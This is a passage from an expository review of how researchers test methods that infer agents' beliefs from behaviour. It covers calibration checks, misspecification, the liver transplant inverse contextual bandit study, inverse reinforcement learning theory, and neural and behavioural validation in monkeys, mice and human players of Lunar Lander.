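Even a high planning score would have shown little about whether a model used the person's beliefs. In 466 of the 485 cases, the best plan for the real calendars was also the best plan under the person's own beliefs, so a planner that ignored beliefs could score 96%. Only the other 19 cases could distinguish such a planner from one that used the person's beliefs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 10 of these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved all 19, and the two smallest models solved none. The 19 cases came from only six calendar tasks, so the sample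 is small.

### Changing a belief to see what follows

Another test is to change an inferred belief inside the program and see whether the program's prediction changes as it should. A pedestrian walking to a café would go somewhere else if they came to believe it was closed. Doering and colleagues ran this test on walks to one of the pedestrian's three favourite places. Halfway through each walk, they set the inferred belief about the destination to "closed" and those about the other three places of that kind to "open", then had the program predict again.

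The predicted probability of the original destination fell by an average of 0.015 for pedestrians the program had trained on and 0.024 for new ones. Both changes were in the right direction but very small. Replacing the pedestrian's preferences instead raised the probability of the newly preferred kind of place by 0.13 to 0.35.

Both falls have p-values of 0.0001 or less if each walk counts as independent evidence. But each set of walks came from only 15 pedestrians, and walks by the same pedestrian tend to be similar. Averaging each pedestrian's walks first leaves 15 values per set and gives p-values of 0.052 for familiar pedestrians and 0.0006 for new ones. The fall is therefore reasonably well established for new pedestrians but uncertain for familiar ones.

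Doering and colleagues also checked the new predictions against what the simulated pedestrian would do. They made the same change to the pedestrian's own beliefs or preferences and had the simulator choose a new destination. The program's first choice matched that destination in 6–22% of cases, and its top five included it in 33–47%, compared with 4% and 21% for random guessing. The best results came from changing preferences. For changes of belief, the figures were 6–9% and 35–37%. Random guessing is too low a baseline in those cases, because the new destination is always one of the three other places of the same kind, so anyone told which place had closed could guess it a third of the time.

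This test covered all the walks, not just those to favourite places. When false beliefs were rare, marking the destination closed raised its predicted probability by about 0.001 instead of lowering it. The falls of 0.015 and 0.024 therefore seem to depend on which walks the researchers included.

A further check may explain why the program responds so weakly. Setting every inferred belief to "open" changed the predicted destinations slightly, with a divergence of 0.024, and shuffling the inferred beliefs changed them by only 0.002. The program may have inferred much the same beliefs for everyone, as a fixed list would give, so shuffling them made little difference. Or it may have relied mainly on preferences and the path so far.

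Even a strong response to a changed belief would not show that the inferred beliefs were right. The change overwrites whatever the program had inferred, so a program that inferred beliefs at random could still respond perfectly. The test shows whether a program uses a belief sensibly once it has one, which is useful to know for planning. Doering and colleagues suggest a version for real people based on natural experiments, such as a disruption announced at a known time.

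### Whether the uncertainty is right

Many methods give a probability for each possible belief instead of a single answer. Such a method is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 78% are correct 78% of the time. In the first umbrella example, the onlooker saw an umbrella and gave a probability of 78% to the neighbour believing 0.6 rather than 0.2. If a researcher simulated thousands of neighbours, half with each belief, about 78% of those carrying umbrellas would believe 0.6.

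One simulated neighbour can't show whether a method is calibrated. A correct method will sometimes be unlucky and give a range that misses the true belief, while a method whose ranges are absurdly wide will almost never miss. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, therefore use many simulations and look at ranks. The procedure is:

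1. Draw a true belief from the prior, the distribution of beliefs that the method assumes before seeing any behaviour.
2. Simulate the neighbour's actions under that belief.
3. Have the method draw several possible beliefs from the distribution it infers.
4. Count how many of these are lower than the true belief. This count is the rank.
5. Repeat many times and plot how often each rank occurs.

Suppose the true belief is 0.40 and the method draws 0.31, 0.38 and 0.52. Two of the draws are lower than the true belief, so its rank is 2. If the method is correct, the true belief and the three draws come from the same distribution, given the neighbour's behaviour. The true belief is then equally likely to take any position among the four, so each rank from 0 to 3 should occur a quarter of the time. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 simulated neighbours, using extreme cases to make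 the patterns clear.

| The method's draws | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Far too close together | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Far too spread out | 125 | 375 | 375 | 125 |
| Always too low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Taken from the prior, ignoring the behaviour | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

An overconfident method produces draws that are too close together, so the true belief usually falls above or below all of them and the plot is U-shaped. An underconfident method produces draws that spread too widely on both sides of the true belief, so the plot has a hump. The test is more useful than a single score because the shape of the plot indicates what kind of mistake to look for.

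The last row shows a weakness. A method that learned nothing from the neighbour's actions would pass, because its draws and the true belief would both come from the prior. Similarly, a program that gave each of Doering and colleagues' destinations a 13.5% chance of being believed closed would be well calibrated but wouldn't help identify which ones were believed closed.

In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) solve this by also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, such as the probability of the observed actions under each belief. Suppose a neighbour whose true belief is 0.4 carried an umbrella on 73 days out of 100. That record is far more probable under the true belief than under most beliefs drawn from the prior. If a method ignores the record, the true belief will therefore nearly always rank highest, and the plot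 will no longer be flat. Modrák and colleagues also extend the test to beliefs that can take only a few values, such as 0.2 or 0.6, by breaking ties at random.

Talts and colleagues stress that the test checks only the computation. The simulated neighbours follow the choice model that the method assumes, so a flat plot can't show that real neighbours follow it too. A method that assumes a loss of 10 from getting wet will still misjudge the beliefs of a real neighbour who would lose 20, however even the ranks are.

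## When the agent does not work the way the method assumes

In a recovery test, researchers usually use the same choice model to simulate the agent and to infer its beliefs. A method is misspecified if the choice model or learning rule it assumes differs from the agent's real one.

Suppose the neighbour puts the chance of rain at 0.4 but chooses more consistently than the researcher thinks. The neighbour's a is 2, and the researcher assumes 1. With a loss of 10 from getting wet and a carrying cost of 3, the neighbour takes the umbrella with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2(4 − 3))) = 0.88. The method looks for the belief that would produce this rate if a were 1:

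10b − 3 = 2, so b = 0.5

More data don't help.

| Days observed | Estimate settles around | Error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

With 10,000 days of data, the method gives a 95% interval from 0.494 to 0.506, but the true belief is more than thirty standard errors away. The standard error measures only random sampling variation, and this error comes from the method's wrong assumption about how the agent works.

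The size of the error depends on the belief. In this example the estimate settles at 0.3 + 2(b − 0.3), so the method estimates a belief of 0.3 correctly, but estimates 0.2 as 0.1 and 0.6 as 0.9. It makes any neighbour whose belief differs from 0.3 look more extreme than they are. A recovery test would not reveal this error if both programs used a = 1 or if both used a = 2.

The wrong answer still describes what someone with a = 1 would have to believe to behave like this neighbour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point about goals: when the assumed decision model is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, describe inferred quantities as projections of behaviour onto a set of models the researcher chooses.

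Sometimes the behaviour reveals the mistake. If the neighbour had a heavier umbrella on some days, with a carrying cost of 5, they would take it 12% of the time, while the method would predict 50%. But some errors can't be detected this way. The neighbour who believes 0.16 and acts on its square root would match the method's predictions for a belief of 0.4, whatever the umbrella's weight.

### The inverse crime

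Physicists and engineers met this problem earlier, in work on inverse problems, which involve working out a cause from its effects, such as the shape of a hidden object from the sound waves that bounce off it. In a textbook on scattered waves, Colton and Kress named it an "inverse crime" to generate synthetic data with the same model later used to interpret them. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) quotes their reason for avoiding this, "to avoid trivial inversion", and their advice that the program that generates the data should be unconnected to the one used to interpret them.

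The simulation that produces the test data can differ slightly or substantially from the model the method assumes, and papers vary in how much difference they require. *AdjointFlow* (2026), which presents a program for problems such as mapping rock from seismic waves, trains it on data from one numerical solver and tests it on data from cruder ones, which changes the arithmetic but not the physics. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) warns that the inverse crime produces overconfident results, and recommends also changing the noise and the way the simulated surface scatters light. By that standard, reprogramming the umbrella simulation in another language but keeping the softmax rule would change almost nothing.

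Wirgin thinks the prohibition goes too far. One of his examples is finding the position of a flat mirror from a single reflected wave. The measurement repeats every half wavelength, so a matched test finds the correct position and infinitely many wrong ones. This shows the researcher that one measurement isn't enough and that a second at another frequency would identify the correct position. A mismatched test can hide the ambiguity. Suppose the data follow p + 0.5p², but the program used to interpret them is based on p alone. A true value of 0.4 then comes out as 0.48, and the program gives no other solutions that might alert the researcher to a problem.

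Wirgin is right that matched tests are good at finding ambiguity, such as the one between b and L in the umbrella example. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a guide to imaging the inside of the body with electric currents, treats a matched test as a natural first check on the program but recommends an independent model for the next stage. Wirgin also argues that answers are accurate only if the model used to interpret the data is close to the one that produced them. That is true, and it is a reason to look for a good model of the real agent, but passing a matched test gives no reason to think one has found it.

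Studies that only compare methods have a narrower defence. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) acknowledges that its tests commit something like the inverse crime, but argues that generating the data differently might lower every method's score and should leave their ranking unchanged. The ranking did stay the same when the researchers varied the blur in their test images. But an experiment on liver transplants shows that the ranking can change when the methods are inferring beliefs.

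### Seven ways to allocate a liver

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, wanted to infer how doctors' beliefs had changed as medical knowledge developed. (Hüyük also led the study of simulated doctors who stop testing.) A contextual bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options, each described by a list of features, and learns from the results. Their model of a learning decision-maker works like this:

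1. A liver becomes available, and the agent sees the patients who could receive it. Eight features describe each pairing, including age, a mismatch in blood type, and blood tests of how well the patient's organs work.
2. The agent thinks the benefit of a transplant is a weighted sum of the features, but is unsure of the weights. Its belief is a normal distribution over possible weights.
3. It draws one set of weights, ρ, from this distribution and chooses by the softmax rule, with the probability of each patient proportional to exp(α × ρ·x), where x is the list of features and α measures consistency.
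4. It finds out how well the choice worked and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

For example, an agent starts with a belief about a single weight, centred on 0 with a variance of 0.01, and the noise in each result has the same variance. It gives a liver to a patient whose feature has the value 1, and the benefit is 0.3. The belief moves halfway, to 0.15, and its variance halves to 0.005. A second result would move the belief only a third of the way to the new evidence and a third result only a quarter, so the agent changes its mind less and less as results accumulate.

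An observer sees the livers, the patients and the choices, but not the agent's belief or the benefit, which Hüyük and colleagues treat as the agent's private judgment of how things went. This makes the problem harder than most in earlier sections, where the observer knew what the agent had seen.

They propose two methods. The first, which they call Bayesian, assumes the four steps above. It guesses a series of benefits and weights that would explain the choices, uses them to improve its estimates of the true weights and the agent's starting belief, and repeats. The second keeps the softmax rule but drops the learning rule. It assumes only that beliefs drift and that small changes from one liver to the next are more likely than large ones, and it samples paths of belief that would explain the choices. It does not estimate the true weights.

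Hüyük and colleagues scored the methods on semi-synthetic data, which combine real situations with choices made by simulated agents. They sampled 500 livers, with two candidate patients each, from the records of the US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network. They set the true weights by fitting a linear formula to how long real recipients had survived, and then had seven kinds of agent make the choices.

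The error is the distance between the agent's average believed weight and the inferred weight, summed over the eight features and averaged over the whole run. For comparison, the table includes the errors from guessing that every feature counts equally and from a standard method that assumes the agent never learns.

| Agent | Equal weights | Assumes no learning | Bayesian method | Flexible method |
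|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary: knows the true weights throughout | 0.477 | 0.252 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Sampling: follows the four steps | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Optimistic: learns the same way, favours uncertain options | 0.391 | 0.241 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
| Greedy: learns the same way, acts on its average belief | 0.385 | 0.248 | 0.120 | 0.149 |
| Stepping: equal weights, then the true ones from halfway | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
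| Linear: moves steadily from equal to true weights | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Regressing: learns until halfway, then forgets | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

On the first four agents, the Bayesian method has errors of 0.12 to 0.14 and beats everything else. On the stepping agent, its error is 0.234, close to the 0.238 that guessing equal weights would give, while the flexible method's error is 0.150. Which of the two methods is more accurate therefore depends on which agent generated the data, and the defence of matched comparisons doesn't hold here.

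Always guessing equal weights would give an average error of 0.238 on the stepping agent, because equal weights are exactly right for the first half of the run and off by 0.477 for the second. Any fixed guess on the straight line between the old weights and the new ones would get the same score, since moving it closer to one set moves it equally far from the other. The Bayesian method therefore did about as well as a method that detected no change. This isn't surprising, since it assumes a learner that is too confident after 250 livers to change its beliefs suddenly. Real doctors might well change theirs that fast, and Hüyük and colleagues included the stepping agent because a new guideline could have that effect.

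The same method predicted the stepping agent's choices quite well, with a divergence of 0.054 between predicted and real choices, compared with 0.562 for a baseline that seems to pick patients at random. A compromise between the old and new weights will often favour the same patient as either set would. A researcher studying real doctors could see that the predictions were good but could not check the inferred weights against the true ones.

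Hüyük and colleagues note that six of the seven agents break their methods' assumptions about beliefs, and take the results as evidence that their approach works despite misspecification. This overstates the case for the Bayesian method, because the optimistic and greedy agents update their beliefs exactly as it assumes and differ only in how they act on them, and the stationary agent is in effect a learner that starts out certain of the right answer. On the linear and regressing agents, which don't follow the learning rule it assumes, the Bayesian method was barely better than the method that assumes no learning.

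They also tried another kind of mismatch, in which the agents used the squares of age, weight difference and one of the blood tests, while every method still assumed a straight-line relationship. On the linear agent, the Bayesian method's error rose to 0.378, worse than guessing equal weights (0.332). The flexible method's error was 0.204. For the stationary agent, the method that assumes no learning now did best.

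The simulations did not test the mistake in the umbrella example, because all seven agents chose with α = 20, the value the Bayesian method assumed. If the agents had been twice as consistent (α = 40), the method would have tended to infer weights twice as large as the real ones, and the errors in the table would have been larger.

### What happened in 2002

Hüyük and colleagues then applied the flexible method to 2,500 real transplants from records going back to 1995. For each liver, they included the patient who received it and two others who were on the waiting list at the time. They report each feature's relative importance, which is the size of its inferred weight as a share of the total.

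In 2000, INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) was the least important feature, and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) was near the bottom. Both became much more important over the following years, less important towards the end of the decade, and more important again after 2015.

These changes fit the history that Hüyük and colleagues give. In 2002, a scoring system called MELD (Model for End-stage Liver Disease) came into use for ranking patients. Leaving out constants, the score is

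9.57 ln(creatinine) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin)

where bilirubin is a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. Doubling a patient's INR adds 7.8 points. Over time, doctors made more use of exceptions, which gave extra points to patients with conditions such as liver cancer that the blood tests don't reflect, so the tests counted for less. In 2015, a cap on exception points made them count for more again. The method had no information about any of these events.

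This is encouraging, because if INR had stayed at the bottom after 2002, there would have been good reason to distrust the method. The result shows that the inferred weights are plausible, but not that they match what the doctors believed, which nobody recorded. A doctor who thought the new score was a mistake but followed it anyway would have produced the same rise in the importance of INR. The data also combine the decisions of many doctors working under shared rules, so it isn't clear whose belief the curve would describe. Any method that tracked the choices reasonably well should have picked up the reform, even if its inferred beliefs were as far off as the Bayesian method's were for the stepping agent.

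Bilirubin is a harder case because it is part of the score, but its importance didn't rise until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that bilirubin has a smaller weight (doubling it adds only 2.6 points), so its effect may have become visible only later, when patients were sicker. They may be right, but they also warn that users should know the relevant events beforehand, and that it would not be valid to run the method and then look for explanations of whatever trends appear. By that rule, their explanation for bilirubin still needs a separate test.

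They write that the method "does not claim to identify the real intentions of an agent", and offer an account of how the agent is effectively behaving. This is a sensible description of the transplant result, but it is a weaker claim than the one tested in the simulations, where the score was the distance between the inferred belief and the one the agent really had.

### How far a small error can spread

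The umbrella and transplant examples show that a wrong assumption can matter a great deal, so it would be useful to know in advance which ones do. The most developed theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the choice model still allow an accurate inference. Their theorems are about rewards, not beliefs, and assume unlimited data.

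They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if both rank every possible way of behaving in the same order, and 1 if the orders are opposite. For a method that assumes the softmax rule, the main results are:

| What the researcher gets wrong | What can happen to the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| How consistent the agent is | It still ranks all ways of behaving correctly |
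| The choice rule, though the agent still takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | It still picks out the best behaviour, but may misrank the rest |
| How actions change the world, by any amount | The distance from the true reward can reach 0.5 |
| How much less the agent values later rewards, by any amount | The distance can reach 0.5 |

At a distance of 0.5, the two rewards are almost unrelated. A method that assumes the agent always acts perfectly is even less robust and tolerates no error in the choice model.

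The mistake in the third row matters for beliefs, because a researcher makes it by assuming that an agent understands its world when the agent has a false belief about how its actions work. Such an agent plans as if it lived in a slightly different world. If the researcher thinks the driver on the icy road knows how the brakes will behave, they will naturally conclude that the driver wanted to skid. Even a small difference between the agent's belief and the one the researcher assumes can matter when large gains and losses nearly cancel out. Someone who thinks they have a 0.51 chance of winning a gamble that wins or loses 1,000 values it at 20 and prefers it to a sure gain of 10. A researcher who assumes they put the chance at 0.50 would calculate that the gamble was worth nothing to them, and might decide that they chose it because they enjoy gambling.

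Skalse and Abate also prove that the inferred reward can be almost as wrong as possible even if the assumed choice model always predicts behaviour close to the agent's real behaviour. But their proof relies on agents who hardly care about anything. For example, if someone is nearly indifferent to getting wet, the inferred preference can reverse when they carry an umbrella on 50.1% of days instead of 49.9%. Skalse and Abate accept that such agents are unlikely, and suggest ruling them out in advance.

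These are all worst-case results. They show that the inference goes badly wrong for at least one reward, but not that it usually does. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that incorrect choice models can cause large errors but that the errors shrink as the model improves. I take this to mean that a better choice model is worth having, even though no theorem guarantees that a nearly correct one is good enough.

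The first row of the table does not hold when the researcher is inferring beliefs. Doubling every reward leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, so a wrong consistency parameter does little harm when the researcher is inferring rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats an expert with a different consistency as one with a rescaled reward. If the researcher had known the neighbour's belief and inferred the losses, assuming a = 1 would have given L = 20 and c = 6 instead of 10 and 3, and the neighbour would still have been indifferent at a 0.3 chance of rain. But a probability of 0.4 can't be rescaled without becoming a different belief, so when L and c are fixed, the whole error goes into the estimate of b.

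A more realistic model doesn't always solve the problem either. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, though behavioural research suggests that they discount the near future more steeply. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) finds that the behaviour of such agents generally contains too little information to identify the best course of action for them. The paper leaves the study of agents that see only part of their world to later research, so its theorems don't cover the food-truck student or the forager. Other recent work drops the assumption that the agent has finished learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) is one example, but it also infers preferences rather than beliefs.

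### Testing on a wider range of agents

The obvious remedy is to test each method on several kinds of agent, as Hüyük and colleagues did. If they had left out the stepping agent, their Bayesian method would have won four of the six comparisons and lost the other two by less than 0.02, so a reader might reasonably have preferred it.

Which method does better overall still depends on which agents are tested. Averaged over all seven agents, the Bayesian method's error is 0.148 and the flexible method's is 0.158. Averaged over the last three, the Bayesian method's error is 0.178 and the flexible method's is 0.141. Four of the seven agents either learn as the Bayesian method assumes or already know the answer, and including more agents that change suddenly would have favoured the flexible method. Reporting the worst result as well as the average helps, since adding easy agents can't improve the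 worst result. But it covers only the agents someone thought to include, and none of the seven represents a doctor who becomes less consistent when tired or ignores half the features on a busy night.

Researchers could also ask another team to build the agents and keep the code secret until the estimates are in, as the guide to electrical imaging advises. This would stop the researchers from tuning their method to agents they know. It works better in physics, where two teams can write independent programs for waves whose behaviour they both understand. Nobody has equations that good for people, and two teams may share the same wrong ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists and machine-learning researchers independently arrived at the same softmax formula for choices. An economist asked to build independent agents to test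 a machine-learning method might therefore use the same formula that the method assumes.

A third approach is to make the method assume less. Timothy Armstrong (2025), in *Misspecification in Econometrics*, finds that much of the work on misspecification does this, by expanding a doubtful model until researchers can defend it as correct. In the umbrella example, the researcher could admit to not knowing a and allow any value from 0.5 to 4. The neighbour's 88% rate of carrying then gives

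b = 0.3 + 0.2/a

| Assumed consistency, a | Inferred belief |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.35 |

The answer is now a range from 0.35 to 0.70. It includes the true belief, but it is wide, and observing more days at the same carrying cost won't narrow it. The flexible method for the transplants has a similar drawback, since it is less accurate than the Bayesian method when the simpler assumptions are right. Its error on the sampling agent is 0.178, compared with 0.140 for the Bayesian method.

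The model also has to be flexible about the right quantities. If the neighbour would lose 20 by getting wet and has a belief of 0.2, a consistency of 2 again produces an 88% rate of carrying. The range from 0.35 to 0.70 misses that belief because the researcher let a vary but not L. Andrews, Barahona and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Estimation Under Misspecification*, similarly find that economic models are reliable only if they are flexible enough to describe the effects of the variable under study roughly correctly. Learning the whole choice model from the data is difficult too. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) ran into serious practical problems when they tried to learn people's biases along with their rewards.

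No matter how researchers combine these remedies, they can test only a finite set of agents that they choose themselves. They can at least check whether any simulated agent behaves like the real one. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found visible differences between human behaviour and behaviour simulated under the usual assumptions. If real doctors switch abruptly after a new guideline and none of the simulated doctors do, a low error on the simulated doctors is little help in judging the beliefs inferred for the real ones.

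## Checking inferred beliefs in real people and animals

Researchers cannot directly read what a person or animal believes, so they have checked inferred beliefs by looking for signs of them in the brain, using them to help people with a task, and comparing them with what people had been told. Each kind of evidence is weaker than a record of the beliefs themselves, but together they can rule out some mistakes that a simulation cannot.

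### From a simulated forager to monkeys

The method Wu and colleagues tested on a simulated forager is called inverse rational control. By "rational" they mean that the agent does as well as it can given its own picture of the task, which may be wrong. Xaq Pitkow, who helped develop the method, explained it in an interview, *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021). Researchers build a family of artificial agents, each of which behaves optimally for a different version of the world. They give every agent the animal's task, find the one that behaves most like the animal, and attribute that agent's assumptions, beliefs and preferences to the animal.

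In the two-box task, nine numbers define each member of the family. Six describe how food comes and goes and how reliable the coloured lights are. The other three are the costs of travelling and of pressing a button to open a box, and the small reward for resting between the boxes. Starting from a guess at these numbers, the method works out what the forager probably believed at each moment, adjusts the numbers to make its actions more probable, and repeats. The simulated forager had the following mistaken picture of the food:

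| Chance per time step | Real value | What the forager assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Because of these mistakes, a forager that empties box 1 and then ignores the light overestimates the chance of new food for the first eight steps and underestimates it after that. In the long run, an unopened box 1 contains food 75% of the time, but the forager would put the chance at 67%.

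From 5,000 time steps, Wu and colleagues recovered numbers close to the forager's own. The recovered model made food slightly too plentiful and the penalty for pressing the button slightly too high, and these errors seem to have partly cancelled out. This is the same trade-off as between the chance of rain and the loss from getting wet. They also ran a new forager with the recovered numbers, and it behaved much like the original. This supports the fit, but the check would not detect errors whose effects on behaviour cancel out.

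*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), from the same group, extended the method to brain activity. It starts with the beliefs inferred from behaviour and tests whether some pattern of neural activity tracks them, changes as they should when new evidence arrives, and leads to the actions the agent takes. The method succeeded, but on simulated agents with artificial brains. Pitkow describes training an artificial neural network to forage and then looking for its "rational thoughts". This was therefore a more elaborate recovery test, and gave no evidence about what real animals believe.

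To look for a belief in a real brain, researchers also need what Pitkow calls a linking hypothesis, an assumption about how neural activity represents the belief. If an animal believes there is a 0.4 chance of food, for example, the activity might be proportional to 0.4 or to the logarithm of 0.4 (−0.92), or it might signal "food" 40% of the time. A researcher who assumed the wrong representation might find nothing even if the inferred belief was right.

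Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, reports the first use of inverse rational control on experimental data. Monkeys used a joystick to steer through a virtual landscape to a briefly visible target, the "firefly". The fitted model captured their behaviour and implied that they valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. It also showed how, when the controls behaved unexpectedly, the monkeys changed the weight they gave to what they saw. Chen proposes looking for the inferred beliefs in the brain.

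Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, computed the beliefs of a monkey foraging among three boxes by assuming that it had already learned how the boxes worked. This assumption makes the calculation easier but rules out the kind of mistake that the simulated forager made. Their simulated test also had a different aim, which was to check whether the method could tell when an agent switched between two ways of behaving.

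### Looking for beliefs in the brain

Other researchers have started from neural activity. In *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex*, Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2023) recorded neurons in three monkeys during a firefly task. The target appeared for about 0.3 seconds, one to four metres away, in a landscape without landmarks. A monkey earned juice if it stopped within 0.6 metres of the target, which the monkeys did on 61.5% of trials on average.

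The researchers used a monkey's neural activity to estimate its distance and direction from the target, and these estimates predicted the monkey's errors on individual trials. This would be expected if the neurons reflected where the monkey thought it was, since a monkey that wrongly thinks it has arrived will stop in the wrong place.

Shahidi, Franch and colleagues (2024), in *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, separated belief from fact more clearly. Two monkeys moved freely between two boxes 1.2 metres apart. After a monkey collected food from a box, more became available there at a random time, on average 10, 15, 25 or 30 seconds later, and stayed until the monkey pressed the button. The chance of food therefore rose with the time t since the last press:

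P(food) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

where τ is the average delay. After ten seconds, the chance was 63% at a 10-second box and 28% at a 30-second box. The monkeys could not see whether food was available, and nothing told them the average delay.

Shahidi and colleagues recorded activity in the prefrontal cortex over 30 sessions. They used the activity before each press to decode how long the monkey had waited and how rewarding that box had recently been compared with the other. They then predicted what would happen next from either the decoded values or the true ones.

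| | Better predictor |
|---|---|
| Whether the press brings food | True values |
| Whether the monkey then switches boxes | Decoded values |
| How long it waits before the next press | Decoded values |

A monkey with a poor sense of time would produce this pattern. Suppose it has waited 8 seconds at a 10-second box, but the wait felt like 12 seconds. The actual wait makes the chance of food 55%, but the monkey expects 70% and reacts to an empty box accordingly. A signal that reflects the 12 seconds will therefore predict the monkey's reaction better than one that reflects the 8, but it will predict food less well.

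This is good evidence that the signal is subjective, though it may not be purely a belief. Growing impatience or a half-formed plan to leave could also predict a switch better than the true waiting time does. Shahidi and colleagues removed activity related to walking, and in a control experiment found no significant difference in head, arm or eye movements before the two kinds of choice. These checks make movement an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a plan, which can exist before any movement. The study supports the idea that monkeys have such beliefs more than it supports any method of inferring them, because it did not infer beliefs from behaviour and then look for them in the brain.

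Shahidi and colleagues also used simulated agents to show that matching, a common summary of behaviour, reveals little about an animal's beliefs. In matching, which is often seen in animals, responses are divided between two sources of food roughly in proportion to the amount of food each has provided. One simulated agent left a food box after a random number of failures, without estimating the chance of food. Another was given the exact chance of food at both boxes and switched when the other box was better by a fixed margin. Both came close to matching, so an animal that matches may have very accurate beliefs about the food or none at all.

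The timing of the real monkeys' presses was more informative. Compared with a rewarded press, an unrewarded press lengthened the next wait by 10% if it followed a short wait and by 42% if it followed a long one. This suggests that the monkeys had a stronger expectation of food after a long wait.

Beliefs are also hard to separate from other influences in mice. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025) examines the expectation a mouse brings to a choice before it sees anything. It finds that this expectation depends on the mouse's previous actions, and that traces of it appear throughout the brain, from early visual areas to those that control movement. The paper considers the objection that some of this activity is really preparation to move, or attention, but argues that the name matters less than the signal's properties, such as predicting what the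 mouse chooses when the image has no contrast. That is reasonable for a study of how the brain makes choices, but anyone trying to infer beliefs needs to distinguish an expectation from a habit, and a mouse that tended to repeat its last action out of habit might produce a similar signal.

Interfering with a brain region can show that it contributes to a behaviour and isn't just active during it. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020) found that when they switched off the orbitofrontal cortex, mice stopped using a strategy based on inferring where food was and used a simpler one instead. This links the region to the strategy, but not to a particular belief at a particular moment.

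Neural recordings can also reveal subjects' mistakes about what their actions do. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (2015) studied subjects who moved a cursor through a brain–machine interface, a device that turns the activity of many neurons into movement. The subjects' neural activity was consistently right for the way they seemed to think the interface worked, but it sometimes sent the real cursor off course. The cursor's path alone would not have revealed this misunderstanding, because many different patterns of activity produce the same movement.

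Researchers have so far done little to compare beliefs inferred from natural behaviour with brain activity. A 2026 study, *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, separately varied the timing of food and the reliability of the cues for freely moving macaques, and described its results as a foundation for later neural studies.

### Helping people land a spacecraft

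Inferred beliefs can also be useful, and Reddy and colleagues tested theirs by using them to help people. Their method uses a person's actions on tasks with known goals to search for beliefs about the controls that would make those actions sensible. It needs more than one task, because the actions of someone heading for a single target are also consistent with believing that every button leads there. With several targets, no such belief explains all the actions.

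The first three experiments were simulated. In the first, simulated users moved around a 7×7 grid with four buttons but were mistaken about what the buttons did, so that "left" might take them down. The method inferred these mistaken beliefs more accurately when they were the same on every square, and when users had given demonstrations for more targets.

In the second, users steered a point that kept drifting after each push, but they believed that the keys set its speed directly and that there was no inertia. They overshot the target or swung back and forth around it. The method recovered both mistaken beliefs from 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets.

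The third experiment used the grid again, this time to infer what the users wanted. A standard method that assumed the users knew what their buttons did inferred the wrong rewards. When Reddy and colleagues gave it the beliefs their own method had recovered, it inferred the rewards accurately. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance, but much worse than first learning the beliefs from tasks with known goals.

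Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. They often crashed without help, as if they underestimated gravity. According to the method, their actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly.

The help worked as follows:

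1. The player presses a control.
2. The program calculates where the craft would go next in the slower game, and takes this to be what the player intends.
3. It chooses the control that will bring the craft closest to that point in the real game.

Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. They took 84 actions a minute, up from 18, and the craft's average speed fell by 30%.

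Reddy and colleagues write that these results give them confidence in the inferred beliefs, although the players' real beliefs are unknown. The results show that the help worked, but they are much weaker evidence about what the players believed.

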